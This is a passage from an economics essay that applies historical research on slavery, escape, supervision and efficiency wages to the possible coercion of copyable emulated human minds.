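Renting copies to the highest bidder puts their skills where they are worth most, but it may also expose them to more coercion. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the most productive employers also use the most coercion. They find that trade in slaves makes the people traded worse off, and that it can lower total welfare even though everyone ends up working where they produce the most.

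Operators might also be able to watch copies much more closely than a landlord could watch serfs. If they could observe and dictate effort perfectly, each gun would save a full unit of wages, and they would buy guns until the next one cost that much. At the original cost of guns, they would buy 10 units, more than in any row of the table, unless the wage reached zero first. Prices and scarcity would then have little effect on how many guns they bought.

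Each landlord also wanted the others to return runaways but was tempted to take in runaways himself, so landlords in Russia and Bohemia relied on the state to enforce the rules. Operators would mostly escape this problem, because a rival cannot lure a copy away with a better offer if the copy has no means of leaving.

The historical tests apply only partly to copies. Klein and colleagues could treat the number of workers in a Bohemian village as fixed because neither lord nor serf could easily change it. In Estonia, plague determined the number of workers. An operator, however, would choose the number of copies, and would probably do so with coercion in mind.

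The outside option may be the easiest term for a government to change. Suppose the law gave every copy a right to leave its job and keep running slowly on public hardware, and this right was worth 5 to a copy. With the value of a success at 25, guns would fall from 5.5 to 4.6, and the copy's payoff would rise from −5.5 to 0.4. Even if it never left, the copy would gain 5.9, which is more than 5 because its operator would have less reason to coerce it. Running copies that slowly would cost the public almost nothing.

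## Quitting, shirking and escape

A right to leave would help a copy even if it never left, but it costs an employer money. A free farmhand can quit in the middle of the harvest or work badly while nobody is looking, and the farmer must either pay extra to prevent this or put up with it. A slave owner avoids some of that expense, so slavery can be profitable even where workers are plentiful, which is where Domar expected it to fade away.

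### Why one more worker can cost more than the wage

Fleisig (1976), in *Slavery, the Supply of Agricultural Labor, and the Industrialization of the South*, assumed for the sake of argument that slavery's only effect on farmers was to let them have as many workers as they wanted. Farmers who relied on free labor could not hire as many as they wanted, either because there were only so many workers nearby, whatever the pay, or because each additional worker was harder to attract than the last.

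Suppose a farmer can attract four hands at $100 a year but has to offer $110 to attract a fifth. If all five must get the same pay, the fifth hand costs the farmer $150, which is his own $110 plus a $10 raise for each of the others. If the fifth hand would add $130 to the value of the crop, the farmer doesn't hire him, even though he would have come for $110. A planter who can rent enslaved people at a going rate of $110 pays that rate for each worker, however many he rents, so he keeps adding workers as long as each one brings in more than $110.

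Economists call an employer's power over wages monopsony. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) summarizes Naidu's 2020 argument that employers have some of this power over free workers, who have their own tastes in employers and do not all move for slightly better pay, whereas the market in enslaved people was closer to perfect competition. By this narrow standard, slavery was better at moving workers to the employers who valued them most, because the workers' own wishes did not count. Allen and colleagues still find that the American economy as a whole would have produced more without slavery.

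Fleisig's model correctly predicted several differences between farming in free and slave states. Whether a state allowed slavery was a highly significant predictor in every comparison, but in most it explained little of the variation. Fleisig did not check whether differences in the prices of land, labor and equipment could have produced the same pattern. The argument implies that slaveholders would run larger farms, and many did, but gang labor could also explain the size of plantations.

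An employer also has to pay free workers more to work in unpleasant places. Allen and colleagues found that in 1860 free workers were scarcer, and their wages higher, in southern counties with a climate suited to malaria. Enslaved people were more numerous there because their owners decided where they lived. The owners still bore some of the cost, since slave prices were lower in those counties.

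The best direct comparison of free and enslaved labor comes from US Army forts, which employed free workers and rented enslaved ones to do the same jobs. Allen and colleagues estimate that the army paid owners 18 percent less than it paid free workers in the same occupation at the same fort, and that it also fed the enslaved workers. On their reading, the owner kept 82 percent of what the worker produced. The forts were not typical of the slave economy, and the figure leaves out what owners lost to illness and flight, but it suggests that owners took a very large surplus.

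Turnover is another cost of free labor. Hanes (1996), in *Turnover Cost and the Distribution of Slave Labor in Anglo-America*, observes that enslaved people in the British Empire and the American South were concentrated in domestic service and in rural businesses such as farms and ironworks. Hanes argues that these employers suffered most when a worker left, because finding a replacement was slow and the work could not wait. A city shopkeeper could probably replace a porter within days, but a rural ironmaster who lost a worker might have to let the furnace go cold. Where slavery was absent, the same kinds of employers used indentured servants, employment agencies, or pay that workers received only if they stayed to the end of the term. These substitutes are good evidence that turnover was a real problem, and they show that employers could solve it without owning people.

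### Making dismissal hurt

A worker who stays can still shirk. If he can walk into an equally good job the next morning, being fired is no punishment, so employers who cannot watch closely have to make the job worth keeping. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out how much this costs. Their no-shirking condition is

w ≥ rV + (r + b + q) × e/q

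Here w is the wage, and rV is the worker's reservation income, the yearly income that would leave him as well off as being unemployed. The cost to him of a year's honest effort is e, and r is the discount rate. Jobs end for reasons other than shirking at rate b, and the employer catches shirkers at rate q.

Suppose the reservation income is 50, effort costs the worker 10 a year, and r and b add up to 0.1.

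| Detection rate (q) | Average time to catch a shirker | Value the job must have over unemployment (e/q) | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 100 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 20 | 62 |
| Instant | None | 0 | 60 |

A worker who shirks saves effort worth 10 a year. If the employer has a one-in-ten chance of catching him each year, he will shirk unless losing the job would cost him at least 100. A wage of 70 is just enough to deter him, because it leaves him 10 a year better off than he would be unemployed, after subtracting the effort, and 10 a year discounted at 10% is worth 100 today. If the employer could detect shirking instantly, it would need to pay only 60, which covers his reservation income and effort. A wage that includes an extra amount to deter shirking is called an efficiency wage.

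Everyone's wages rise when jobs are easy to find. For the whole labor market, Shapiro and Stiglitz rewrite the condition as

w ≥ B + e + (e/q) × (b/u + r)

where B is the unemployment benefit and u is the unemployment rate. With a benefit of 40, effort of 10, q at 0.5, and r and b at 0.05 each, the wage is 61 when a tenth of workers are unemployed, 71 when a twentieth are, and 101 when only one in fifty is. At full employment no wage is high enough. Some unemployment therefore persists in the model however willing people are to work for less, since an employer who hired them for less could not trust them to try.

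An owner can punish without firing, and so doesn't need to pay an efficiency wage. Better inspection makes forced work easier to check, but it also lowers the efficiency wage that employers must pay free workers. It therefore favors ownership only if it saves owners more on supervision than it saves employers on wages. Suppose an enslaved worker costs 45 to keep and 15 more to supervise than a free worker, whose wage is 70. The ownership surplus is 10. If perfect inspection cuts the extra supervision cost to 5 and the free wage to 60, the surplus is still 10.

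Employers of free workers have another remedy, which Shapiro and Stiglitz mention. Workers could post a bond and forfeit it if caught shirking. In the example, a bond of 100 that earns interest would deter shirking as effectively as the extra 10 a year, so the wage could drop to 60. But few farmhands had close to 100 to deposit, and a dishonest employer could accuse an honest worker to keep the money.

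### What escape cost owners

Owners avoided the costs of workers quitting but had to pay to prevent escape, and they passed much of that expense to the public through curfews, patrols and laws that required enslaved people to carry passes. *Fugitivism* (2016), a book on people who fled slavery, also describes the risk owners took by giving workers more freedom. Along the North Carolina coast, owners often hired out enslaved sailors and fishermen, who gained considerable independence, along with the skills and local knowledge to escape and help others escape.

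More than 50,000 enslaved people ran away each year, counting short absences and failed attempts, but permanent escapes were rare. The 1850 census recorded 1,011, or about 0.03 percent of the 3.2 million people enslaved (Hummel and Weingast 2006, *The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*). Historians have therefore wondered why southern politicians fought so hard for a stricter law on runaways, and some concluded that the politicians were defending southern honor.

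Hummel and Weingast think the average is misleading, because most runaways were able-bodied men in their prime, the people who fetched the highest prices, and because escape was far easier near the free states. They estimate that 5.68 percent of prime-age enslaved men in Delaware escaped for good in 1850, compared with 0.34 percent in Missouri and 0.02 percent in South Carolina. To turn this risk into a price, they use

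price with risk = (1 − p) × price without risk × 0.10/(0.10 + p)

where p is the yearly chance of permanent escape and the interest rate is 10 percent. A man who would sell for $1,200 if escape were impossible is worth $1,080 at a risk of 1 percent a year, $760 at 5 percent, and $540 at 10 percent.

Before the 1850s, prime field hands usually sold for about 10 percent less in Richmond than in Charleston. Under the formula, a yearly escape risk of 1 percent, about three times Missouri's rate, would explain that gap. The census probably missed many escapes, so the risk in Virginia may have been that high, but better cotton land farther south would also help explain the gap.

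The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 is a better test because it made escape harder without changing the soil. Federal commissioners could order an accused person's return based on an affidavit from the claimant's home state. The accused had no jury and could not testify, and the commissioner earned $10 for ruling that the person was a slave and $5 for ruling otherwise. Officials could force bystanders to help. Anyone who obstructed them risked a $1,000 fine, six months in prison, and another $1,000 in damages for each person who got away.

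*Slave Escape, Prices, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* (Lennon 2016) found that the Act raised slave prices in the northern slave states by as much as 35 percent relative to those farther south. Newspapers also carried fewer advertisements for runaways, and owners offered smaller rewards. The 35 percent figure looks high, because in Hummel and Weingast's formula it would mean that the Act had eliminated an escape risk of about 3 percent a year, which is possible for Delaware but not for Missouri. In an earlier version of the study, Lennon used probate records to estimate that about a quarter of the price gap between the Upper and Deep South disappeared after the Act. That estimate is more plausible, and it still implies that buyers cared a lot about escape.

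Enforcement of the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 was fairly effective. Hummel and Weingast cite a count of 332 cases in the ten years after the Act, in which almost 90 percent of the accused were sent back south. The census recorded 803 permanent escapes in 1860, a fifth fewer than in 1850, although the enslaved population had grown by more than a fifth. Slaveholders still complained. Wingert (2023), in *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860*, opens with a Missouri slaveholder who went to Indianapolis in 1853 to claim a man named John Freeman. He had reason to think the matter would take a few hours. The claim failed because Freeman was a free man, but he spent about two months in jail before witnesses proved it.

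The chance of escape also affected people who never ran away. Allen and colleagues found that in southern counties farther from the free states, the enslaved population was denser, owners reported fewer fugitives, and the rewards they offered were smaller relative to a worker's value. Prices for enslaved people were only slightly higher there. Allen and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive, since distance from the North is correlated with many other things. But owners near the border clearly had a reason to sell people to places they could not escape from. Between 1830 and 1860 the enslaved share of the population fell from 23 to 13 percent in Maryland and from 4.3 to 1.6 percent in Delaware. Living near the free states raised a Maryland family's chance of escape, but also the chance that a trader would take one of them to Mississippi.

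### Stopping free workers from leaving

Employers do not need to own workers to stop them from quitting. Until 1875, an employee in Britain who broke a contract committed a crime. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013) found in *Coercive Contract Enforcement* that prosecutions rose when the price of textiles, iron or coal rose. A coal boom, for example, gives every mine a reason to hire and miners under contract a reason to leave for better pay. The rise in prosecutions is what one would expect if employers used the courts to keep workers whom rivals wanted.

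After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more and responded more strongly to booms in the counties that had prosecuted most. So the law had held down the pay of people who were legally free, mostly when they could have earned more. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues reproduced all of the study's regression tables in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*.

After slavery ended in the British West Indies in 1838, many freed people preferred farming small plots on land they did not legally own to working on plantations. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, by Dippel, Greif and Trefler, examines 14 sugar islands from 1838 to 1913, where planters lobbied governments to evict and jail these smallholders. This made life off the plantation worse and so lowered the wage that would bring people back.

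The islands differed in how easily smallholders could stay out of the planters' reach, and this changed over time for reasons outside anyone's control. Where staying out of reach became easier, planters lost power, fewer people went to jail, agricultural wages rose, and fewer people worked for the plantations. Dippel and colleagues attribute most of the wage increase to the reduced coercion of smallholders. This is some of the clearest evidence that abolishing ownership does not by itself end coercion, since planters could still make it hard for people to refuse them for decades after they could no longer sell them.

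### Copies that can quit

Copying mostly removes Hanes's reason for owning workers. If a trained copy resigns, the employer can hire another copy of the same person within minutes, provided one is willing. Turnover would still hurt a long project, because the copy who left would know things that no other copy had learned.

An employer who kept backups could get around a right to resign. Suppose a copyable engineer resigns on Friday, and the firm restarts her from Thursday's backup, removes whatever upset her, and tells her nothing. In effect, she has not quit. A right to resign therefore has to include control over one's own backups.

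Efficiency wages are a bigger problem for the argument that low wages make ownership pointless. Suppose the copy that costs $10 a year to run needs another $1 a year to make honest effort worthwhile. A copy without work can pause itself at almost no cost, so if jobs are very hard to find, it will accept $11. But if employers detect shirking at a rate of only 0.1 a year, and r and b again add up to 0.1, they have to pay $12 to prevent it. An owner who spends $10 on running costs and $1 on supervision would then keep a surplus of $1 that would not exist under perfect inspection. Ownership could therefore still be profitable with billions of copies competing for work, although poor inspection would probably make owned copies more expensive to supervise as well.

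The threat of dismissal is even weaker for the short-lived copies that Hanson expects to do most of the work, because a copy that will end this evening has no job to lose tomorrow. If the earlier figures of 50 and 10 are daily amounts and the average job lasts one day, b is 1 per day. If the employer detects shirking at a rate of 0.1 per day, the wage must then be 160 instead of 60. Instead of threatening dismissal, an employer could rely on the copy's good character or check every piece of work, and an owner could use pain.

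A better answer may be to make someone else answerable for the copy. In Hanson's scenario, all the copies of one person form a "clan", which negotiates wages and accepts liability for its members. A clan with savings could post the bond that a farmhand could not afford, and if one copy shirked, all the others would lose future contracts. The clan would also know its members' habits better than any employer could. If clans worked this well, free copies could be nearly as cheap to motivate as the perfectly inspected workers in the example, and owners would gain little by avoiding efficiency wages.

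### Copies that cannot escape

Allen and colleagues describe the limit that escape puts on an owner's demands. An enslaved person will stay as long as

value of staying ≥ P × value of freedom − (1 − P) × punishment

where P is the chance that an escape succeeds. Suppose freedom is worth 100 and the punishment for a failed attempt is a loss of 50. If the odds are even, the owner has to offer a life worth at least 25. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, a life worth −35 is enough to keep the person from trying. If escape is impossible, the owner can push conditions all the way down to −50.

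For a copy on its owner's hardware, P is close to zero. How badly the operator can treat the copy then depends only on how severe the punishment can be. That severity has no obvious limit, because the operator can restore a copy that breaks down under torture and continue.

The only other way out is to stop existing. Hanson expects ems to have a right to end themselves in most cases, which would be a real, if terrible, protection for an owned copy. If being switched off is worth zero, no copy with that right would have to accept a life worth −50. The operator could start the same copy again, but it would presumably make the same choice, so the operator would get no work until it improved the terms or found a saved state that would tolerate them. An operator with full ownership would refuse to grant the right.

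A copy might also escape by sending a duplicate of itself to a computer run by allies. This would free the duplicate but leave the sender where it was. Frederick Douglass, by contrast, could expect to be free himself if he reached New York. A copy planning this kind of escape has to care about a duplicate that shares its past but will live a separate life, and the sender will face the punishment if it is caught.

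Companies might be able to trap copies without owning them. Free copies would need independent hardware to move to, much as the freed people of the West Indies needed land. Companies that employed copies could lobby for rules against independent hosts, perhaps in the name of security, as planters lobbied to limit freed people's access to land. Their workers might then be legally free but unable to leave.

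### Theft

Theft replaces escape as the danger. Hanson expects most ems to fear "mind-theft" because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. When slave traders kidnapped a free man from Philadelphia, his family knew he was gone. A thief who copies an em needs only the file and a computer to enslave the copy, and the original and its employer may not notice because the original is still at work.

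Theft also threatens lawful owners. Suppose a template earns its owner $1 million a year more than its copies cost to run. At 10 percent interest, that income is worth $10 million if the template is perfectly secure. Suppose further that every site where the copies run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the template each year, and that one leak ends the income because pirates undercut the price. Hummel and Weingast's formula then gives these values:

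| Sites running the template | Yearly chance of a leak | Value of the template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $9.9 million |
| 100 | 9.5% | $4.6 million |
| 1,000 | 63% | $0.5 million |

A planter who lost one field hand to Pennsylvania still had the others, but a single leaked copy of a mind would ruin its owner's whole investment. Owners would therefore have good reason to keep their copies in a few heavily guarded buildings, which would also make escape and outside inspection harder.

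Free copies face the same calculation, with more than money at stake. Any employer that runs a copy on its own machines could steal it, so a sensible copy would insist on working from a computer it trusts or ask for higher pay. The fear of enslavement would make free labor more expensive and therefore enslavement more profitable.

A thief would have trouble selling the file because every buyer could copy and resell it, and the price would soon fall to almost nothing. The thief would usually do better to keep the stolen copies hidden and sell what they produce. That would be easy for anonymous work such as writing software, but harder for work that needs a name attached. Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand clans whose members everybody recognizes, and a client could ask the clan whether it had sent this copy.

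In 1850 a Maryland senator proposed that the US Treasury compensate owners for runaways they couldn't recover because of northern hostility. Senators from the Deep South opposed the plan because they expected owners near the border to stop guarding people and collect the money, so that the federal government would end up buying the freedom of the border states' slaves. Compensating operators for stolen templates would also make them careless, but the copies would go to another owner, whereas a careless planter's enslaved workers might have escaped to freedom.

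Hanson predicts that mind-theft would arouse great moral outrage, and lawful owners and free copies would both want the police to hunt for stolen minds. But they would disagree about what should happen to the copies the police found. If the law treated copies as property, the police would have to return them to the original owner or delete them as contraband.

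## Measuring and supervising work

When workers cannot escape, their owner still has to find out how much they can do. A planter who bought a man had legal title to everything the man could produce but did not know how much that was, and the man had good reason to hide it. Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, argues that the cost of finding out how much slaves could produce, and of making them produce it, determined where slavery lasted and how owners ran it. He calls this the cost of policing.

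Barzel first imagines an owner who can supervise work at no cost. A free worker stops for the day when an hour's rest is worth more to him than an hour's pay. The owner gains nothing from an enslaved worker's rest, so he makes him work until another hour would add less to output than it costs in food. The owner provides enough food to sustain that work and takes the rest of the output. An enslaved person should therefore produce more than an equally able free person, and also eat more.

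Real owners had to pay for supervision, so they stopped where more of it would have cost more than it brought in. Workers kept control of any effort beyond that point. Barzel's later work on property generalized this: anything a person owns has many attributes, and those the owner cannot measure cheaply go to whoever is in a position to use them. A planter might control what an enslaved woman did while an overseer stood nearby, but only she knew how fast she could work.

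### Tasks and quotas

Owners could watch people work or check what they had finished. Watching was effective only while the overseer was looking. The journalist Frederick Law Olmsted, who toured the South in the 1850s and whose accounts supply many of Barzel's examples, saw field hands stop working each time the overseer rode to the other end of the line.

Checking results worked better, but it required a standard to judge them against. On one estate that Olmsted visited, women burned the ground to kill weed seeds, and each normally had a fixed patch to finish in a day. After heavy rain some patches were harder to burn than others, so the women worked by the day under a driver, an enslaved foreman, instead of by the patch. They covered no more than a quarter of the usual ground. The owner called them lazy. The wet ground must explain some of the difference, but he had no good way to tell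 how much.

Owners gave the same daily task to people of very different strength. Barzel argues that they did so because a quota fitted to each person would have given everyone a reason to look weak. Suppose one man can hoe 120 rows and another 80. If the owner sets each man's task at his apparent limit, the stronger man has a reason to pretend he can hoe only 80. If both get the same task, the stronger man gains by working fast, because he can stop early. Olmsted saw some people finish by two in the afternoon.

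A weaker man cannot finish a quota set for a stronger one. Barzel thinks this is why even owners who cared only about money sometimes worked people to death, since excusing the weak would have given the strong a reason to feign weakness. Owners reduced the problem by rating people as quarter, half, three-quarter and full hands. Barzel also predicts that they would have valued gangs of uniform strength, though he admits that his evidence is scanty.

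### What the cotton scales measured

Cotton was easier to measure than most crops because an overseer could weigh each person's basket every evening. In *Accounting for Slavery* (2018), the historian Caitlin Rosenthal describes printed account books, the best known by Thomas Affleck, with spaces to record how much each person picked each day and how much each person's price rose or fell over the year. She argues that such figures were especially useful to planters because their workers could not quit. A northern mill owner who learned which workers were fastest might lose them the next month.

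Surviving records from 142 plantations contain more than 700,000 daily entries on the cotton picked by about 6,200 people. Average daily picking quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. The historian Edward Baptist attributes the increase largely to torture. In his account, owners weighed the cotton, whipped people who fell short, and kept raising the quota. If he is right, cotton planters fitted quotas to individuals and used the whip to overcome people's reasons for holding back. But planters were also breeding cotton that was easier to pick, which may explain some of the increase.

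The daily weights of cotton picked are not enough to separate these causes, or even to separate speed from hours. Pseudoerasmus (2015) points out in *The Baptist Question Redux* that if people went from picking 25 pounds in an eight-hour day to 100 pounds in a twelve-hour day, their daily total quadrupled but their hourly rate rose only 2.7 times. Naidu plotted whippings for one plantation and concluded that whipped people worked harder, but the graph is unpublished and shows only a correlation. The same correlation could appear if an overseer set higher quotas for the best pickers and therefore whipped them more often.

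### Whiskey, wages and buying oneself

Because owners could not use all the work enslaved people were able to do, enslaved people had some time and strength left to sell. They grew food on small plots, hunted, and earned cash for work beyond their task. Owners tolerated this when the money was spent on food, since a better-fed worker produced more, but they tried hard to keep people from buying whiskey. Some gave out the week's food on a Wednesday so that nobody could trade it for drink on Sunday. One manager sold flour to enslaved people below cost and offered the local liquor sellers far more than their land was worth if they would move away.

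It is harder to explain how some skilled people bought their own freedom within ten years. If an owner could extract everything a man was able to produce, the man's price would equal everything he could earn above subsistence for the rest of his life, and he would have to work just as hard for that long to pay it.

A hypothetical enslaved carpenter could clear 220 a year above his keep if he worked for himself, but his owner cannot judge carpentry and gets only 120 a year out of him. At 8 percent interest and with 20 working years left, he is worth 1,178 to the owner. He could borrow that sum to buy his freedom and repay it in a little over seven years. If the owner could extract the full 220, the price would be 2,160 and repaying it would take all 20 years. The carpenter pays for his freedom out of the gap between 120 and 220, which exists only because the owner cannot measure and enforce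 his best work.

The executor of an estate told Olmsted about an enslaved man who he thought should have been earning $150 a year. In one year the man had brought in only $18 and cost $45 in medical care. The executor offered him his freedom for about $400. The man took extra work in a tobacco factory, got some help from a free brother, soon paid the whole sum and left for Philadelphia.

Owners who let some people buy their freedom gave other enslaved people a reason to seem worthless. The archdeacon of Barbados objected to self-purchase for this reason, and Barzel notes that an owner could gain by announcing that he would never sell anyone their freedom.

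### Were slave farms more efficient?

Barzel tested his predictions against figures from *Time on the Cross* (1974), by the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman. They had reported that slave farms in the South were 28 percent more efficient than free farms there, and that enslaved people ate over 10 percent more calories than free people. Both findings match his predictions.

Fogel and Engerman measured efficiency by dividing a farm's output by a weighted combination of its inputs. In simplified form, the index is

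A = Q / (L^0.58 × K^0.42)

Q is the value of output, L is labor, and K is land and equipment combined. If two farms have the same land, equipment and number of workers, and one produces 128 while the other produces 100, the first farm's index is 28 percent higher.

But L counts people and their time without measuring how hard they work. If each enslaved person did 53 percent more work than a free one, that alone would produce the 28 percent advantage, because 1.53^0.58 is about 1.28. Barzel makes a similar point about plantation size. Fogel and Engerman had found that larger plantations were more efficient, which they took as evidence of good organization. Enslaved people were 11 percent of the workforce on the smallest farms and 95 percent on the largest. If they worked twice as hard as free people, which Barzel calls an arbitrary assumption, the index would be 6 percent too high on the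 smallest farms and 47 percent too high on the largest.

Fogel and Engerman hoped to overturn the belief that enslaved workers were inferior, and credited these workers with a work ethic like their owners'. Barzel finds this puzzling, since people who gained nothing from extra work had every reason to do as little as possible. In his view, the "special quality" of plantation labor was only that owners could force it.

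Other critics doubted the 28 percent itself. David and Temin (1974), in *Slavery*, a long review of the book, argued that getting more work out of people by force is not efficiency in any useful sense. A critic in The New York Review of Books complained that the index could not support the book's conclusions, partly because it covered only 1860. The economic historian Gavin Wright argued that demand for cotton was exceptionally strong that year. If a plantation gets 70 of every 100 in sales from cotton, a 40 percent rise in the cotton price lifts its measured output from 100 to 128, while a neighbor who grows only corn stays at 100, even if nobody on either farm works harder.

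Barzel replied that the critics had given reasons for bias but had not recalculated the figure and shown that it reversed. That was fair, but his own test requires the advantage to come from harder work, not just to be above zero. A boom in cotton prices would produce an advantage that looks the same. The finding on calories supports him a little better, because a cotton boom should not increase people's appetites.

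Events after emancipation are stronger evidence. If gangs raised output by a quarter or more, planters could have shared the gain with freed people and kept the gangs together. Many planters tried to run gangs for wages, but freed people refused to work that way, and most plantations broke up into family plots worked for a share of the crop. Sutch and Roger Ransom estimated that freed people supplied about a third fewer hours per head than they had under slavery, partly because women and children did less field work. In British Guiana, planters who had harvested two sugar crops a year had to go back to one. Evidently the extra output from gangs was not worth enough to freed people to make up for working in them.

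Wright also doubted that cotton needed gang labor. Conversable Economist's *Slavery and the History of US Economic Growth* (2020) quotes his view that slavery was essential for sugar, because free workers would not go where it grew or accept the conditions, but that farms of any size could grow cotton efficiently. On this account, large cotton plantations existed because slave owners needed something for their slaves to do.

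### Why employers used the whip

An employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries can reward good results or punish bad ones. Since both give the worker a reason to try, it is not obvious why an employer would choose to hurt workers. *Why Were Workers Whipped?* (Chwe 1990) uses a formal model to show that threatening pain can be rational, and that employers inflict it on workers whose alternatives are bad.

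Suppose a worker succeeds nine times in ten with effort and four times in ten without it, and the effort is a burden of 10 to the worker. To make the effort worthwhile, the employer has to make the worker's outcome better by 20 after success than after failure. The employer can do this with a bonus, a beating, or both, and the cheapest mixture depends on how good the worker's alternative to the job is.

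| Worth of the worker's alternative | Bonus after success | Pain after failure | Employer's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 10.8 |
| −12 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A worker with a good alternative will quit if beaten unless the employer pays extra to compensate, so the employer might as well pay a bonus instead. Employers can use pain in place of money when a worker's alternative is so bad that the worker has to accept the beatings. Chwe uses this reasoning to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child laborers and not adults.

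In this example, every worker tries, but one time in ten the result is bad and a worker who has done nothing wrong is whipped. The employer must carry out the punishment, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to try next time. An employer who could see effort directly could make the same threat and never have to whip anyone who tried.

### Force for effort, rewards for care

*Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) assumes that pain works better in some jobs than in others, unlike Chwe's model, in which it works equally well in any job. Pain makes people work harder but less carefully, partly because fear and anger help with heavy physical work and hurt precise work. The paper therefore predicts that owners used force where effort mattered most, as in mines and on road gangs, and rewards where care mattered more, as in crafts and household service.

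The silver mines of Potosí, in present-day Bolivia, fit this pattern well: unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pickmen who cut it from the rock were free. Ironworks in Maryland and Virginia, unlike the mines, tended to pay enslaved workers for extra output. Many enslaved miners in the Colombian Chocó gained their freedom, which also fits, because they recovered gold from river gravel, a job that takes more care than strength. After slavery ended, the turpentine camps of the American South were among the last places where employers still used pain to drive workers.

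Care also matters when a worker can ruin something valuable. Fenoaltea estimates that on an American plantation the property a resentful worker might damage, such as animals, tools and buildings, came to about $200 per enslaved person, a quarter of the average price of an enslaved person. In a Roman vineyard, the vines that one man could tend cost about five times his price to establish, or as much as he and four dependents would have cost together. An afternoon of bad pruning could undo years of growth. According to Fenoaltea, this greater risk of damage is why gangs gave way to other arrangements on Roman estates but not in the cotton fields. The Roman farming writer Columella told owners to find an overseer who could manage men without cruelty, and to let people rest in the infirmary even if they were only pretending to be ill.

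Fenoaltea's theory also explains the geography of slavery better than Barzel's does. Barzel suggested that slavery stayed in warm places because winters elsewhere left little work to do and too little light for working indoors. Fenoaltea answers that Lancashire, which is farther north than any of the contiguous United States, ran its mills even when it was dark outside.

### Rewards for what an owner cannot check

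*Slavery and Information* (Dari-Mattiacci 2013) explains the same pattern by what the owner knows. An owner has to recognize bad work to punish it, which is easy when a picker brings in a light basket and very hard when an agent sells a cargo in a distant port. If the agent comes back with 60, that may have been the best price available, or another day's search might have found a buyer at 100. Whipping him for bringing 60 might punish an honest man, and accepting 60 gives him no reason to search. Suppose the owner lets him keep a quarter of anything above 60, and a day's search is as unpleasant to him as losing 5. If he expects to find the buyer at 100, he will search, since he would keep 10. The owner would gain 30.

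In the model, owners had to reward people whose work they could not judge, and they freed those who did it well. Dari-Mattiacci finds that people in such jobs were more likely to be freed in both Rome and the Atlantic world.

Of 79 men whom Athenian owners freed in one run of records from the fourth century BC, only 12 worked in agriculture, and none of the 56 women did. Owners in the American South freed about 0.06 percent of enslaved people each year in the 1850s. Based on tax receipts, Roman owners in the first century BC freed an estimated 16,000 of three or four million enslaved people each year, roughly eight times the American rate. Over 30 years, at constant rates, about one person in eight would go free in Rome and fewer than one in fifty in the South. In *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, Temin (2001) argues that the higher chance of being freed made Roman slavery very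 different from slavery in the Americas, because it gave people a reason to cooperate with their owners.

Field hands had much less chance of buying their freedom. Moes, who thought owners would often gain by letting people buy themselves, found accounts of two planters who had allowed it. Fenoaltea traced both accounts to one man, John McDonogh of Louisiana, who ran a brickyard and a construction business staffed by excellent craftsmen. McDonogh also refused $5,000 for a man whom he let buy his freedom for $600, so he was probably not trying to maximize his profit.

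The difficulty of checking work cannot fully explain manumission. In the West Indies, house servants and craftsmen knew their owners personally and could earn cash, while field hands mostly lacked both advantages. Southern states also restricted manumission by law. The work of Roman business agents was about as hard to check as any, yet Fenoaltea notes that they were more likely to stay enslaved than other people whom owners governed by rewards. Roman law probably explains this, because a slave could act for an owner in ways that a free agent generally could not.

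Most jobs that needed care were also hard to check, so history seldom separates the two theories. They disagree about jobs that have one feature and not the other:

| Work | Needs much care? | Easy to check? | Fenoaltea expects | Dari-Mattiacci expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking cotton | No | Yes | Force | Force |
| Selling a distant cargo | Yes | No | Reward | Reward |
| Digging rock of unknown hardness | No | No | Force | Reward |
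| Copying a manuscript | Yes | Yes | Reward | Force |

The disagreement over why owners offered rewards is fairly minor for historical slavery but matters a great deal for copies, because an operator could make many more kinds of work easy to check. If owners offered rewards only because they lacked information, operators would have little reason to offer them for that work. Better measurement would change much less if rewards were the only way to get careful work.

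### Measuring a mind with its duplicates

A planter who saw a light basket could blame the picker, the row or the weather. The operator of a copyable mind could test its performance by running the same mind on the same task ten times. Caplan's forecast relies on tests of this kind.

Suppose a copied bookkeeper takes six hours to do a set of accounts, and the operator suspects her of dawdling. The operator starts ten more copies from the state she was in that morning and gives them the same accounts, which they finish in four hours on average. Neither ability nor the difficulty of the accounts can explain the difference, since all eleven are the same person doing the same work. If luck usually changes the time by about 10 percent, a two-hour gap is very unlikely to be luck. If the other ten also take six hours, the accounts were probably just hard, and the operator has no reason to punish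 anyone. With this kind of comparison, the unlucky worker whom the employer in Chwe's model whips one time in ten could mostly escape punishment.

Checking one job in a thousand this way adds 10 runs per 1,000 jobs, which raises running costs by 1 percent. For a copy that costs $10 a year to run, that is 10 cents. If the copy could earn $10.10 a year as a free worker, the checks would use up the owner's entire margin. By comparison, overseers and drivers cost a planter far more than 1 percent of what he spent to keep the people they watched.

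Copying would also remove the need to set a different quota for each worker, because all copies of one mind start with the same abilities. A planter who pushed a man until he collapsed might lose the price of a prime field hand. An operator could find the limit by pushing a test copy until it broke down, then set the quota just below that point and delete the copy, paying only for a few hours of hardware.

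Test copies might hold back, though, and comparing them cannot reveal this if they all do it. Ten copies of one bookkeeper have the same memories and the same reasons, so if one decides to spend six hours on four hours of work, the others probably will too, even without talking to each other. Enslaved people who wanted to keep the pace down had to trust their neighbors, because a single fast worker could show that the others were able to do more.

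An operator could try to break this unanimity by offering a few copies a real prize for speed, or by starting them from a state saved before the bookkeeper knew that anyone owned her. If she used to work for a wage, her old time sheets would also show how fast she can work. The operator could also tell different copies different stories and use whichever story got the fastest work. A wary bookkeeper could defeat these tactics only by working at the same slow pace whatever anyone told her, which would mean giving up the real rewards as well as the false ones.

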